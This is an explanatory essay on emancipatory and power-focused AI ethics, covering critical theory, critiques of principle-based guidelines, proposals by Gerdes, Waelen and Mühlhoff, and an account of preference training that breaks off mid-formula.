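# Emancipatory AI ethics and whose interests AI should serve

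## Emancipation, domination and the usual method of applied ethics

Emancipatory AI ethics starts from relations of power. Its practitioners ask who gains power from an AI system, who loses it and who had a say, and they want to change those relations as well as judge them. The approach draws on critical theory, a tradition of social thought that began in Germany between the world wars. The usual method of AI ethics is instead to apply general moral principles to a given system and weigh the interests of everyone it affects.

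Emancipation means overcoming social domination so that people can direct their own lives, individually and together. Domination is an ongoing relationship in which one party can control another without having to justify it to them. A tenant whose landlord may evict without giving a reason is dominated even if the landlord is kind and never evicts anybody, because the tenant's home still depends on the landlord's goodwill. Oppression is broader and covers the ways in which laws, institutions and habits hold a whole group down, for instance by keeping its members out of good schools or well-paid work. It can exist without any single person being in control.

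Hiring software can involve both domination and oppression. An applicant whom the software rejects, with no explanation and nobody to appeal to, is in much the same position toward the company that runs it as the tenant is toward the landlord. If the software also rejects women more often because its makers trained it on the records of employers who preferred men, it adds to an existing oppression. Engineers could correct that bias without changing the domination.

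### Critical theory and the interest in emancipation

In its narrow sense, critical theory is the work of the Frankfurt School, several generations of philosophers and social theorists whose tradition began at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. Karl Marx had expected industrial workers to free themselves and everyone else. By the 1930s this looked unlikely in Germany. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), the workers lacked revolutionary consciousness and would soon embrace fascist politics. The institute's members turned to psychology, economics and the study of mass culture to find out why people go along with arrangements that harm them.

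Max Horkheimer, the institute's director, set out the programme in his 1937 essay "Traditional and Critical Theory". He used "traditional theory" to mean research that takes the existing social order as given and looks for regularities in it, on the model of the natural sciences. He did not think such research invalid, but he objected that researchers who adopt a society's categories without examining them reinforce its distribution of power, whatever they intend. For example, a statistician today who uses past hiring decisions to predict which applicants are "employable" adopts the employers' view of who is worth hiring. A critical theorist, on Horkheimer's account, also examines the social position of the research itself, and works in "a dynamic unity with the oppressed class" toward the "abolition of social injustice".

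The broad sense of the term includes feminist theory, critical race theory, and postcolonial and decolonial theory, each of which developed alongside a political movement. Like the Frankfurt School, these theorists aim to diagnose power relations in order to help end domination. They have also corrected the school's work. Critics have faulted Habermas, the leading figure of its second generation, for largely ignoring the domination of women and minorities and for a view of history that takes too little account of the continuing effects of colonial rule.

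Horkheimer assumed, without much argument, that human beings have an interest in emancipation. Honneth (2019) explains in *Is there an emancipatory interest?* that some of Marx's contemporaries already saw that if people have no such interest, the demand for social progress is only a moral "ought" with no support in history. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) tried to supply the missing argument in *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968).

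Habermas argued that human beings have three deep-seated interests, each of which guides a kind of inquiry. The technical interest in predicting and controlling the natural environment guides the natural sciences and the social sciences that look for testable general explanations. The practical interest in mutual understanding guides the interpretive social sciences and the humanities. The emancipatory interest is in overcoming dogmatism, compulsion and domination, and his examples of inquiry that serves it were psychoanalysis and a version of Marxist social theory. These interests are distinct from scientists' personal motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, a palaeontologist with no application in view still works under the technical interest, because the methods are those of controlled observation and general law.

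With hiring software, an engineer pursuing the technical interest measures how well the program's scores predict whom employers hire. Someone pursuing the practical interest asks recruiters and applicants what they mean by a good match. Someone pursuing the emancipatory interest asks why this company gets to decide which applicants an employer sees, and what keeps the applicants from contesting it. Improving the program's accuracy addresses only the engineer's concern. Habermas regarded technical control as a legitimate interest of the whole species, but he objected to technocracy, in which elites avoid a public argument about values by turning questions about the good life into technical problems for experts.

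Habermas largely abandoned this framework in the early 1970s, after critics pointed out that psychoanalysis is a poor model of liberation because analyst and patient do not meet as equals. Honneth makes a more fundamental objection. By modelling society on a patient in therapy, Habermas treated humanity as a single subject struggling with its own hidden constraints and lost sight of conflicts between groups. Honneth tries to rebuild the emancipatory interest on those conflicts. His correction also applies to AI. A company that sells hiring software and the applicants it screens do not share an interest in finding out how the software works, and an ethicist who attributes that interest to "society" as a whole overlooks the conflict between them.

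### Standard applied ethics and its merits

AI ethics usually follows the method of standard applied ethics: an ethicist takes a given system, applies general principles or moral theories to it, and weighs the interests of everyone affected. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) summarises these theories and principles. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes, and the best known of them, the utilitarians, seek the greatest net well-being. Deontologists judge an act by the duties people owe one another and the corresponding rights. In Immanuel Kant's version, nobody may treat another person purely as a means. Since consequentialists and deontologists disagree about hard cases, many practitioners work from a short list of principles on which most moral theories converge. Medical ethics has a well-known list of four: respect for autonomy,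 doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (non-maleficence) and justice. The Menlo Report of 2012 offers a similar list for computing research.

Researchers can apply the Menlo Report without first becoming ethicists, which is a large practical advantage. The rule that like cases deserve like treatment restrains favouritism. Because the reasons are public, people who disagree can find out where their reasoning differs. Kohno and colleagues describe conference committees that cannot agree whether a paper is ethical when some members are adding up harms, others are defending rights, and neither side has noticed the difference. The method also includes equal concern, since a utilitarian gives a cleaner's suffering the same weight as a minister's and Kant's rule protects both. People with little power can use such reasons to challenge the powerful.

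Lists of principles are common in AI ethics. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin et al., 2019) surveyed 84 sets of guidelines and sorted their contents under eleven principles, none of which appeared in all 84. The table gives seven of the principles, with some of the words the survey counted under each.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Words counted under it include |
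|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, understandability |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | inclusion, equality, equity, non-discrimination |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | security, safety, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

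Transparency appears in 87% of the documents and solidarity in 7%. Inclusion, equality and equity were all counted under justice, which left little to count under solidarity, so the gap doesn't establish that the people who write AI guidelines care about openness and forget the weak. According to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), Thilo Hagendorff surveyed 22 guidelines, grouped solidarity with inclusion and social cohesion, and found that category in half of them.

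The list of headings is more telling than their order, because none of the eleven is power or domination. Freedom and autonomy comes closest to emancipation, and it appears in two in five documents. A company could satisfy the most popular principle by publishing exactly how its software ranks applicants, yet the applicants would still have no way to change or refuse the ranking. Hagendorff found that most of the authors in his sample were men. His findings also cast some doubt on how usable the guidance is, since only one of his 22 documents included notes on applying the principles technically, and those were few.

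### Ideal and nonideal theory

In political philosophy, starting from principles is called ideal theory. It describes what justice would require in a society whose members all complied with its rules, while nonideal theory starts from existing injustices. John Rawls, an influential twentieth-century American political philosopher, held that ideal theory has to come first. He argued that without a picture of a just society, reformers have nothing to aim at and no systematic grasp of what has gone wrong.

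Charles Mills attacked that order of work in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005). He objected to theory that relies on "idealization to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual". Philosophers who work this way, he argued, abstract from domination, exploitation, coercion and oppression, and this omission benefits some people. A picture of society without domination is most convincing to the privileged, because their own lives come closest to it. Ignoring domination then helps to protect it, which is why Mills called ideal theory an ideology. He is best known for his work on race and did not belong to the Frankfurt School, but Ng (2025), in *Social freedom as ideology*, places him beside Honneth as one of two prominent contemporary critical theorists who object to ideal theorizing.

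Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, makes the same charge against AI research. Two scholars from different disciplines can easily agree that fairness is a virtue and build a mathematical model of it, but they would find it much harder to agree on what fairness demands in various real cases. Abstraction therefore helps people from different disciplines work together. It also suits the technology companies that fund much of the work, since debates about formulas seldom extend to their contracts or labour practices. Estrada argues from experience of the field and offers no measurements, so the paper gives grounds to suspect these motives for abstraction more than it proves them. The point about formulas is easier to check. Hiring software can satisfy a rule that it select men and women at equal rates even if nobody outside the company can find out why it rejected a particular woman.

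Defenders of ideal theory can fairly reply that a model that leaves something out does not deny that it exists, just as a physicist who ignores friction does not deny friction. This answers the accusation that ideal theory is false, but it is less effective against the accusation that a whole profession has focused on the wrong questions. Mills's side also relies on an ideal, since anyone who calls domination wrong has at least a rough idea of relations without it. *Ideal theory in social ontology as ideology* takes a reasonable middle position, placing ideal and nonideal theory on a continuum and arguing that the balance needs to shift away from the strongly ideal end.

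### Where values enter an AI system

Starting from actual conditions means, for AI, starting from the decisions that people take when they build and use a system. Value-setting is the name for all the decisions that fix what the system aims at, permits and counts as a good result. They fall at six points, which look like this in the case of hiring software:

- Problem: a company decides to help employers screen applicants, when it could have helped applicants find out which employers underpay.
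- Data: its staff choose whose records the program will learn from. People who never applied, because they expected a rejection, leave no record.
- Labels: somebody marks each past applicant as a success or a failure. Success may mean that a manager hired the person, or that the person stayed two years, or that the person was glad to have the job.
- Training objective: engineers turn the labels into a quantity for the program to maximize. With chatbots, the quantity often comes from judgments of which of two answers is better.
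- Written rules: the company lays down what the system must never do, such as take an applicant's age into account, and how it should handle doubtful cases.
- Deployment: employers decide which jobs to use it for, whether a person reviews the rejections, and whether an applicant may opt out.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its makers, its users or people at large intend or value. It mostly concerns the training objective and the written rules. An ethicist who brings a list of principles shortly before release can still ask for better data or a human reviewer, but by then it is usually too late to discuss the choice of problem. The affected people are those whose lives the system changes, whether or not they use it or anyone consulted them. In this example they are the applicants, who made none of the six decisions.

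### One dilemma under three kinds of analysis

Kohno and colleagues use "emancipatory ethics" as an umbrella term for the critique of ideology and for some versions of care ethics and feminist ethics. Its central idea is an emancipated life, in which everyone can know and pursue their own "true interests". Its practitioners analyse the inequities and power structures that stop people from reflecting on their interests and acting on them. They publish the analysis and help those affected to contest these structures and demand change. That can mean including people with less power in a decision or inviting them to lead it. Unlike consequentialists or Kantians, practitioners do not sort acts into right and wrong. Many critical theorists avoid the word "ethics" altogether because they associate it with telling other people what to do.

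Under this definition, inequality is a target because it blocks reflection, whether or not it is morally wrong. But objecting to that blocking still requires a modest moral commitment to the view that people ought to be able to work out and pursue their own interests. Horkheimer made his moral objection more explicit by speaking of injustice.

One of the paper's invented dilemmas shows the difference in practice. Company B runs an AI system that matches job applicants with employers. The public suspects it of racial and gender bias, but nobody has proof. Thieves break into the company's servers and post everything online, including every application, every past match and the model itself. A research group saves a copy. Many applicants then publicly ask for every copy of the data to be permanently deleted, and the public copies disappear. The researchers must decide whether to use their copy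 to find out if the system is biased and propose remedies, or to leave the data alone.

A consequentialist tells the researchers to study the stolen data. Being able to find a job one is qualified for is a measurable part of well-being, and the research could help many people do so. The theft has already done its harm. Analysts expect Company B to handle a hundred times as many applicants per month in five years, so the future beneficiaries far outnumber the victims of the breach. Kohno and colleagues reach the same verdict whether they count happiness, satisfied preferences or objective goods. They make it somewhat easier to reach by stipulating that any applicant who loses a place when the bias is removed will still find a job they want.

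A Kantian tells the researchers to leave the stolen data alone. The applicants' right to privacy covers data they meant to keep private, wherever it has ended up, and they have asked for it to be deleted. The researchers would have to keep their copy even after publication, in case Company B disputed the results. Doing this for the sake of future applicants treats the present ones solely as means. Asking the present applicants for consent would not help, since the researchers would have to look up their names in the stolen files.

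Kohno and colleagues work out only the consequentialist and Kantian analyses, though they note that real researchers might let representatives of the breach victims, and of the people whom bias could harm, lead the decision. Their definition of emancipatory ethics allows a fuller treatment. An applicant cannot tell whether the software rejected her because of her race, so she has no definite complaint, and employers never see the people it filtered out. Only Company B can check, and in the story nobody can make it do so. The theft accidentally made it possible for others to check, but it harmed the applicants. It also gave the researchers power, because they now hold the files and both analyses leave the final choice to them.

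An emancipatory analysis would therefore lead to proposals about who decides. The researchers would explain publicly why it took a burglary for outsiders to find out whether a hiring system discriminates. They would let the applicants decide what to do with the files, and would support a demand for a standing right to inspect such systems, so that future applicants do not have to rely on stolen files.

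This is harder to carry out than either verdict. The Kantian's difficulty about consent returns, because the researchers cannot use the files to find the people in them. They can approach applicants who have already spoken publicly and organizations that represent job seekers. The applicants who have spoken want deletion. Those whom the software wrongly rejected may not know it and so have had no reason to speak. If the two groups disagree, the definition gives no rule for settling the disagreement, and somebody has to decide in the meantime whether to keep the files. The researchers also cannot easily claim that the applicants who want deletion are mistaken about their own true interests. Critics accused Herbert Marcuse, a first-generation member of the Frankfurt School, of paternalism for relying on an objective account of what people need, and the researchers would be open to the same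 charge.

The approaches can also work together. Kohno and colleagues suggest that anyone doing a consequentialist or duty-based analysis in an emancipatory spirit should centre it on inequity and power. A utilitarian can, for example, count dependence on an unaccountable company as a harm. Kohno and colleagues also observe that the researchers would not have needed the data if Company B's system had been unbiased and secure from the start. That would have spared the researchers their dilemma, but the applicants would still have had to take the company's word that the system was unbiased and secure.

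## Two proposals to rebuild AI ethics around power

Kohno and colleagues offer emancipatory ethics as one kind of analysis among several. In separate 2022 papers, Anne Gerdes and Rosalie Waelen go further, arguing that the whole field of AI ethics should organize itself around power. Gerdes, a Danish ethicist, argues that the technology industry has captured the field's research agenda and that researchers should take it back. Waelen, who was then writing a dissertation at the University of Twente, argues that AI ethics is already a critical theory, although its practitioners seldom call it one. They want much the same thing, but their accounts of the field's current state are hard to reconcile.

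### Who pays for the questions

Gerdes begins with the money technology companies spend on sponsoring leading AI conferences and funding research, some of it on ethics. She relies on Abdalla and Abdalla, who compared the largest technology companies' influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on public health research. They worry that researchers who depend on an industry come to choose questions that suit it, possibly without realizing it, though they do not accuse sponsored researchers of faking results. A company that sells face recognition to the police, for example, has much more reason to fund work on making it equally accurate for everyone than work on whether the police should have it.

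The companies' influence extends beyond their own grants. When their products cause problems, other funders pay for research on solutions. Gerdes gives the example of two Danish foundations that offered 100 million kroner in 2019 for research to strengthen democracy in a data-based society. She thinks such research is worthwhile, but the industry's products still determine its subject. Companies also advise governments directly. Denmark's finance minister picked the general manager of Microsoft Denmark and Iceland to head a new board on the digitalization of the public sector.

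Abdalla and Abdalla want researchers to declare their funding and universities to state their position on industry money. They would also separate AI ethics from computer science. Gerdes resists this separation because ethicists who do not understand a technical proposal cannot criticize it well.

Later research supports part of her case. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) used papers' acknowledgements to trace direct funding. Papers funded by Big Tech were cited more, and their own citations were more insular and leaned more toward recent work. The study covers AI research in general, and strong teams may attract both money and citations, so it does not show that the money changed what researchers chose to study. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives a more pointed example, an article recommending a path for AI policy in which five of the seventeen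 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, did not disclose their for-profit industry affiliations.

Turning down company funding would not make researchers independent. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the companies also generate and control the data needed to study their products. Several experts interviewed in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubt the rigour or neutrality of industry research, and a policy manager at a non-profit called it "very problematic" that everyone assumes the AI labs have the best scientists. Yet the industry's data and research talent are valuable, and many of those interviewed want closer collaboration across sectors. Gerdes asks for a research community that sets its own direction, but says less about how it would get the evidence.

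### Value-sensitive design and the politics it leaves out

The second part of Gerdes's argument is about method, and it applies to researchers who aren't paid by companies. She says much of AI ethics consists of cleaning up after the industry, and the field's preferred tools suit that job. The most developed of these tools is value-sensitive design. Its practitioners find out who has a stake in a planned technology, ask what those people value, and try to build those values in from the start.

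In a later refinement, the value hierarchy, designers turn a value into norms, which are goals or constraints for the technology, and then turn the norms into design requirements (Maocheia-Ricci and Law, 2026, *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies*). For hiring software, the value might be fairness. The norm could be that equally qualified men and women have equal chances, and the requirement could be that their selection rates differ by no more than a few percentage points.

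Gerdes objects that the procedure takes place within a project that others have already decided on. The participants can argue about how the software ranks applicants, but they have no obvious opportunity to ask why employers should have such software or why applicants have so little bargaining power. She grants that value-sensitive designers have done good work with vulnerable groups, including homeless young people, and that leading figures in the method have begun to list power among its unsolved challenges.

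Her clearest example comes from Kate Crawford's account of face recognition at IBM. The company's system worked for white men but had trouble identifying women, especially women with darker skin. IBM responded with a new data set called Diversity in Faces, whose labels still sorted everyone into two genders and a set of races. IBM treated the failure as a shortage of varied faces and never questioned its right to decide what kinds of people there are.

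*Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) cites a different criticism, made by Noëmi Manders-Huits, who argued that a method that only asks stakeholders for their values gives designers no way to distinguish moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". The usual remedy is to add an explicit ethical theory. Maocheia-Ricci and Law propose a general way to build design methods from political philosophies. A team could, for instance, start its design work from a theory of what people should be able to do and be.

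This would bring politics into design, as Gerdes wants. A team that believed in workers' control would give a warehouse worker's wishes more weight than a manager's. But the team would still start work after someone had decided to design something, whereas Gerdes wants researchers to be free to conclude that nobody should build the system.

### Siding with the weaker party

Gerdes wants researchers to begin with the people whom AI harms most and who have the least say, rather than let companies set the agenda. She draws on the sociologist Howard Becker, who observed that knowledge claims count for less when they come from people low in a hierarchy, and that their superiors can easily dismiss such claims as complaints.

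In one of her Danish examples, which involves no computer, psychologists may test parents when the authorities consider taking a child into care. Greenlandic parents in Denmark failed these tests more often than Danish parents did. The tests ask people to read facial expressions and interpret inkblots, and psychologists judged the answers by the standards of Danish culture. Denmark's digital strategy includes the future use of data to predict child neglect. A model trained on past decisions would reproduce the tests' bias against Greenlandic parents, and a mother who objected would have to dispute both the psychologist's assessment and the model's prediction.

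Gerdes finds a model of how to do better in the early Scandinavian projects in system development. Researchers "teamed up with the weaker side", which in practice meant the trade unions. They studied with union members how new computer systems affected their work and autonomy, tried to influence laws and labour agreements, and argued in public for democracy at work. One of the first projects began in Norway around 1970, when the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union. The project helped bring about agreements that gave employees a right to information about planned systems and their own representatives to deal with them.

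Unlike a group of stakeholders invited to a design workshop, a union is still there after the researchers leave, and it can hire its own experts, bargain and strike. The model is limited because job applicants and people on benefits seldom have such an organization. Researchers who want to side with them first have to find out who can speak for them. The Scandinavian tradition grew into participatory design, and two of its veterans, Susanne Bødker and Morten Kyng, have complained that politics has largely gone out of that field as well.

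Gerdes also insists that researchers should not treat AI as inevitable. She quotes Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who argued in 1976 that computers had arrived "just in time" to save America's political and social institutions from reform. Welfare offices, for instance, were growing beyond what they could manage, which might have forced the country to rethink welfare, but computers allowed it to continue as before. If he was right, a new machine can put off a political decision, and anyone who calls the machine unavoidable contributes to the delay. Gerdes does not oppose machinery itself. In the history she relies on, even the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines, soon saw that their real conflict was over how the owners organized labour.

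### Waelen's four views of power

Waelen starts instead with what AI ethicists write. She describes a critical theory as one that studies power relations to promote emancipation and tries to change society as well as diagnose it. She takes her definition of emancipation from Rainer Forst, a contemporary Frankfurt School philosopher. To show that AI ethics is a critical theory in this sense, she also needs a definition of power, and scholars have never agreed on one. She follows the political theorist Mark Haugaard, who treats the rival definitions as tools and keeps each one that captures something the others don't. This leaves four definitions, and hiring software can involve power in all four senses.

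| View of power | What power is | With hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | A capacity to bring about significant outcomes, even if nobody uses it | An applicant loses the ability to find out what employers know about her |
| Episodic | One party gets another to act or think differently than they otherwise would | Applicants rewrite their histories in the words the program rewards |
| Systemic | Laws, institutions and norms settle who can exercise power over whom | Employers may reject people by machine without giving reasons |
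| Constitutive | Power forms the habits, beliefs and identity of those under it | A person whom the program keeps rejecting comes to think of herself as unemployable |

Waelen uses these views of power to reinterpret the common principles of AI ethics. Transparency concerns dispositional power, because people who understand what happens to their data have more control over how AI affects them. Privacy does too, because it means being able to decide who knows what. Justice mostly concerns systemic power, specifically which power relations in a society are acceptable. Trust concerns protection from other people's power. In a trustworthy relation, A has power over B, but B need not worry that A will abuse it. Freedom and autonomy involve several views of power at once. She concludes that a concern with emancipation and empowerment underlies all the principles, and that AI ethics is therefore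 a critical theory of one particular technology.

She expects three main benefits. Ethicists, engineers and lawyers could compare problems in the common language of power. An analyst could work through the four views to find problems that a checklist misses. Emancipation would also give the principles of AI ethics a common aim. Critics had complained that they lack one, unlike the principles of medicine.

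The translation works well for justice but goes wrong for trust. The tenant with the kind landlord has no need to worry, yet he still dominates her. Similarly, a company could earn its users' trust without being answerable to any of them. Transparency can also leave applicants as powerless as before. The principles protect things related to emancipation, but some of them fall well short of it.

Waelen's (2023) dissertation, *The Power of Computer Vision*, adds a test for when power is a problem. Power is unavoidable; parents, for example, have it over their children. It becomes objectionable when it significantly limits people's autonomy, meaning their ability to follow their own judgement and shape their own life story. Waelen applies this test to software that analyses images. Employers can now use cameras to check whether employees chat with one another or smile at customers. The employees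 will probably behave as the employer likes, but they no longer do their job well of their own accord, and they learn from the surveillance that nobody trusts them to.

### A captured field or a critical one

Waelen examines the principles and debates of AI ethics, while Gerdes asks who pays for the research and which questions never come up. A field can be full of emancipatory language and still serve the industry. Companies can easily fund work on transparency and fairness, both on Waelen's list, as long as it leads to better products and nobody asks whether the companies should have their market position.

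Gerdes is largely right by Horkheimer's standard. Horkheimer required critical theorists to examine the social position of their own research, and Waelen's translation of the principles does not show that AI ethicists do so. Her claim is more convincing as a proposal for what the field should become. By 2023 Waelen herself spoke of "a paradigm change in AI ethics" and suggested a new name, "critical AI studies", both of which would be less necessary if the field were already a critical theory.

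Waelen's latest essay, *Existentialists wanted* (2026), moves a little further towards Gerdes's position. She complains that other researchers take philosophical work on AI seriously only when it addresses AI's ethical and societal implications, often with advice for policymakers and developers. Gerdes had made a similar complaint about questions being narrowed to fit a technical practice. But Waelen proposes a different remedy, in which philosophers help ordinary users make sense of their lives with AI.

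*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) offers the most useful reply to both proposals. Ratti distinguishes ethicists who judge what AI systems do by moral and political standards, ethicists who try to build such standards into the systems, and ethicists who study how AI changes a shared practice such as medicine or education. He argues that many critics of the field blame one group for not doing another's work. Critics who say that principles are too vague to follow treat them as rules. Principles give general orientation, much as a constitution does, and particular communities have to work out the detailed standards.

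This is a good defence of principles against one of the charges that led Waelen to look for an alternative. Ratti groups her with the defenders of principles because she too judges AI by an external standard, though hers is based on power rather than the usual list of principles. His defence is less effective against Gerdes, who can agree that designers and critics have separate jobs and still object that industry money favours the designers. Ratti himself observes that much of the ethical work in building AI happens inside companies, where ethicists have to persuade colleagues to accept limits that might reduce profits.

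In *Politicizing Data*, Asaro (2023) doubts that ethics is the right discipline for examining power. He also sees weaknesses in any attempt to base social policy on individual responsibility, and he calls for theories that start from social values and systemic power. Waelen could reply that her idea of autonomy covers groups as well as individuals, but most of her examples describe how a technology affects one person at a time.

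### Institutions, companies and the rest of us

Siding with the weaker party and analysing power leave open what anyone should set up in practice. Saxena, Wall and Lewis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics*, try to fill that gap. They divide existing approaches into those that rely on the good conduct of organizations, as Google does with its AI principles, and those that rely on wider frameworks, such as the one on ethically aligned design from the engineers' association IEEE. Neither kind pays much attention to the emancipation of the people for whom AI is designed.

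Their alternative draws on critical realism, a philosophy of science which holds that unseen structures and mechanisms underlie the events people observe. On this view, changing an outcome requires changing the conditions under which the mechanisms operate. Saxena and colleagues discuss three such mechanisms: ethical training for AI professionals, citizen engagement, and freedom of AI information. Freedom of information would help the applicants in the hiring example most, because they need to find out about something before they can contest it. Training would help them least, since it leaves every decision with the same professionals. The phrase "for whom" AI is designed is also difficult to apply, because when a welfare agency orders a fraud detection system for its own use, the claimants flagged by the system are not the customers.

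Rainer Mühlhoff, a German philosopher and mathematician, focuses on the companies. In *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) argues that the applied ethics of AI largely ignores power and has reached an impasse. The book closes with a *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, in which he says ethicists should first ask how the current arrangement came to look natural and whose interests it serves, and only then judge it and propose regulation. He asks who will benefit, who will gain power, who is heard and what the business model is.

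In the *Manifesto*, Mühlhoff writes that researchers who look for bias or measure fairness provide a free service to an industry that should do this work itself. Elsewhere in the book he is more careful, and says that findings of bias risk becoming free bug reports unless researchers also question what the system is for. The careful version is better, because a woman whom hiring software wrongly rejects benefits when someone fixes the bug.

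He also says that the companies, rather than their AI systems, need to be aligned, and that a democratic public does this by regulating them. That is a reasonable demand, but it does not solve the technical problem, because even a company under perfect democratic control would have to make its system do what the law required.

Mühlhoff's most original contribution concerns consent. If thousands of people reveal online that they are pregnant or use drugs, a company can train a model on their data and use it to guess the same facts about a job applicant who has told nobody. He calls the interest in avoiding such guesses predictive privacy. Refusing to share her data does not protect the applicant, because the model was trained on other people's data, and anonymous data may have been enough. Her refusal can protect her only if a great many others also refuse, or if a law prohibits the practice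 for everyone.

### Five requirements

None of these authors lists in one place what an emancipatory approach demands. The five requirements below are a synthesis of their texts, and each author would probably want to change something in it.

1. Start from the dominated. The inquiry begins with the people whom others can control without answering to them, and with what those people think is wrong. This is Gerdes's call to side with the weaker party, together with Becker's warning about whose knowledge counts.
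2. Trace harms to power. Waelen's four views and Mühlhoff's questions both lead from a faulty system to the people who control it and the conditions that give them control. Ratti recounts the case of a health program that judged Black patients healthier than equally sick white ones, because it took past spending on care as a sign of illness. A better measure would repair the program. An analyst who traces the harm goes on to ask why the Black patients had less access to care.
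3. Give affected people authority. They need the power to change a decision, as the Scandinavian unions had when they bargained. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which applies the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's theory of injustice to the standard tests for AI models, counts participation without authority over its terms as powerlessness.
4. Keep refusal open. Gerdes's rejection of inevitability means that "no" has to be a possible answer, and Mühlhoff's work on prediction shows why communities as well as individuals must be able to give it. According to *Participatory AI* (2025), people who face a severe imbalance of power sometimes need tools to resist a system, because a part in designing it will not be enough.
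5. Aim to change the relation. A better outcome does not suffice if the same party can take it away tomorrow. Waelen's definition of critical theory includes changing society, and Gerdes and Mühlhoff both look to law and public policy to make the change last.

These demands can conflict. Workers who gain real authority over a monitoring system may accept it in exchange for higher pay, which leaves them under the employer's control by their own agreement. A researcher who overrules them to emancipate them takes away the authority the approach was meant to give them.

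### Scholarship and activism

In a 2017 anthology on the ethics of technology, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that ethicists should be wary of activism because it expresses a personal standpoint, which may damage their credibility and their scholarly work. They also have a professional duty never to claim expertise they do not have. A philosopher who campaigns against a welfare algorithm may know little about welfare law, public budgets or statistics.

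Gerdes addresses this objection herself. She accepts that researchers must respect the limits of their expertise, but replies that people who live with a system are experts too. They know things about it that its designers do not, and researchers can work with them. She points to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which holds that research should be rooted in the communities that technology affects most. She also appeals to Habermas's emancipatory interest, and argues that without it researchers miss the social patterns behind a technology.

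Her reply deals better with expertise than with credibility. If industry money can steer researchers toward convenient questions, so can loyalty to a union. The best defence is to separate the choice of a question from the answer. A researcher who works with warehouse staff may decide to study whether scheduling software shortens their breaks. If the records show that it does not, she has to say so, and her partners need to know beforehand that she will. Gerdes does not spell out such a safeguard. Mühlhoff makes credibility harder to establish by writing, as he openly says, for sympathetic readers without trying to win over sceptics.

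Still, Hansson's objection would apply equally to much research that nobody calls activism. A researcher who only measures how well the scheduling software meets its targets has also taken a side, because the employer chose the targets.

### A standard of right and wrong

The other serious objection is philosophical. Someone could use critical theory to map every power relation around an AI system and still have no way to decide which ones should end. Waelen concedes that critical theory takes a normative stance but is not a full normative theory like utilitarianism or Kantian ethics, which explain what makes an act wrong.

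The traditional answer is immanent critique, in which the critic shows that a society fails to meet standards it already professes. A company that claims to hire on merit, for instance, contradicts itself if it lets no one check whether its software does so. The critic needs no theory of justice to make this point, and the company cannot easily reject a standard it has advertised. But the method depends on the standards people hold, so the critic can find no contradiction in an employer who openly prefers docile workers and buys software to find them.

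Waelen's test of autonomy goes beyond professed standards, but it is hard to apply when interests conflict. In one of her examples, an insurer puts a camera in its customers' cars to judge how they drive. She agrees that encouraging safe driving is sensible, but objects that people should be free to develop and follow their own judgement. Pedestrians may care more about how safely the customers drive than about that freedom. Waelen says that the effect on autonomy has to be proportionate, which leaves open how large an effect is acceptable and who decides.

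Forst offers a firmer criterion based on what he argues is a basic right to justification: anyone who exercises power over others owes them reasons they could not reasonably reject. No one may claim a privilege while denying it to others, and the reasons must hold for everyone affected. The insurer might be able to justify a camera that only detects drivers using their phones, since drivers are pedestrians too, but it could hardly justify selling the footage. On this view, the insurer's power is wrong because the insurer cannot give the drivers such reasons or does not have to.

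*Digital Domination* (2025) reaches a similar standard from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which equates freedom with not being subject to arbitrary and unaccountable power. The paper applies this idea of freedom to digital advertising and social media algorithms, and finds domination in both individual lives and politics. By this standard, the insurer wrongs its customers if nothing prevents it from misusing the footage, even if it never does.

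So critical theorists have a criterion, though they have to take it from moral and political philosophy. Applying it is difficult because somebody must judge whether the drivers' objections are reasonable. If the insurer is the judge, the right to justification gives the drivers very little protection.

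## The researchers and paid raters who supply a chatbot's values

A company that trains a chatbot usually hires raters to judge its answers, and its researchers write the instructions the raters follow. The raters' judgments then shape the replies that millions of people receive. This process is called preference training, in which engineers train a model on people's or other models' judgments of which of two answers is better. Its best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Of the six points at which values enter an AI system, preference training covers the labels and the training objective.

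### From a rater's choice to a chatbot's reply

The company's researchers first write instructions for the raters. Many researchers ask for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, a formula borrowed from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. They then collect prompts, have the model write two answers to each, and ask raters to pick the better one. Suppose a user writes that her employer has stopped paying her for overtime. Answer A suggests a friendly talk with her manager, and answer B explains how to complain to the labour inspectorate. Seven in ten raters choose A, perhaps because the instructions recommend a calm tone.

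The engineers use thousands of such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. They usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians developed for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores, and answers with equal scores each have an even chance. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the raters' choices as closely as possible. For the overtime question, the best fit is a probability of 0.7, which requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

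In the last step the engineers train the chatbot itself to write answers that score highly. They subtract a penalty when it strays from the model they started with, because a chatbot that pursues the score alone tends to drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. If β is the weight of that penalty, a chatbot that reaches the optimum has these odds of giving A instead of B:

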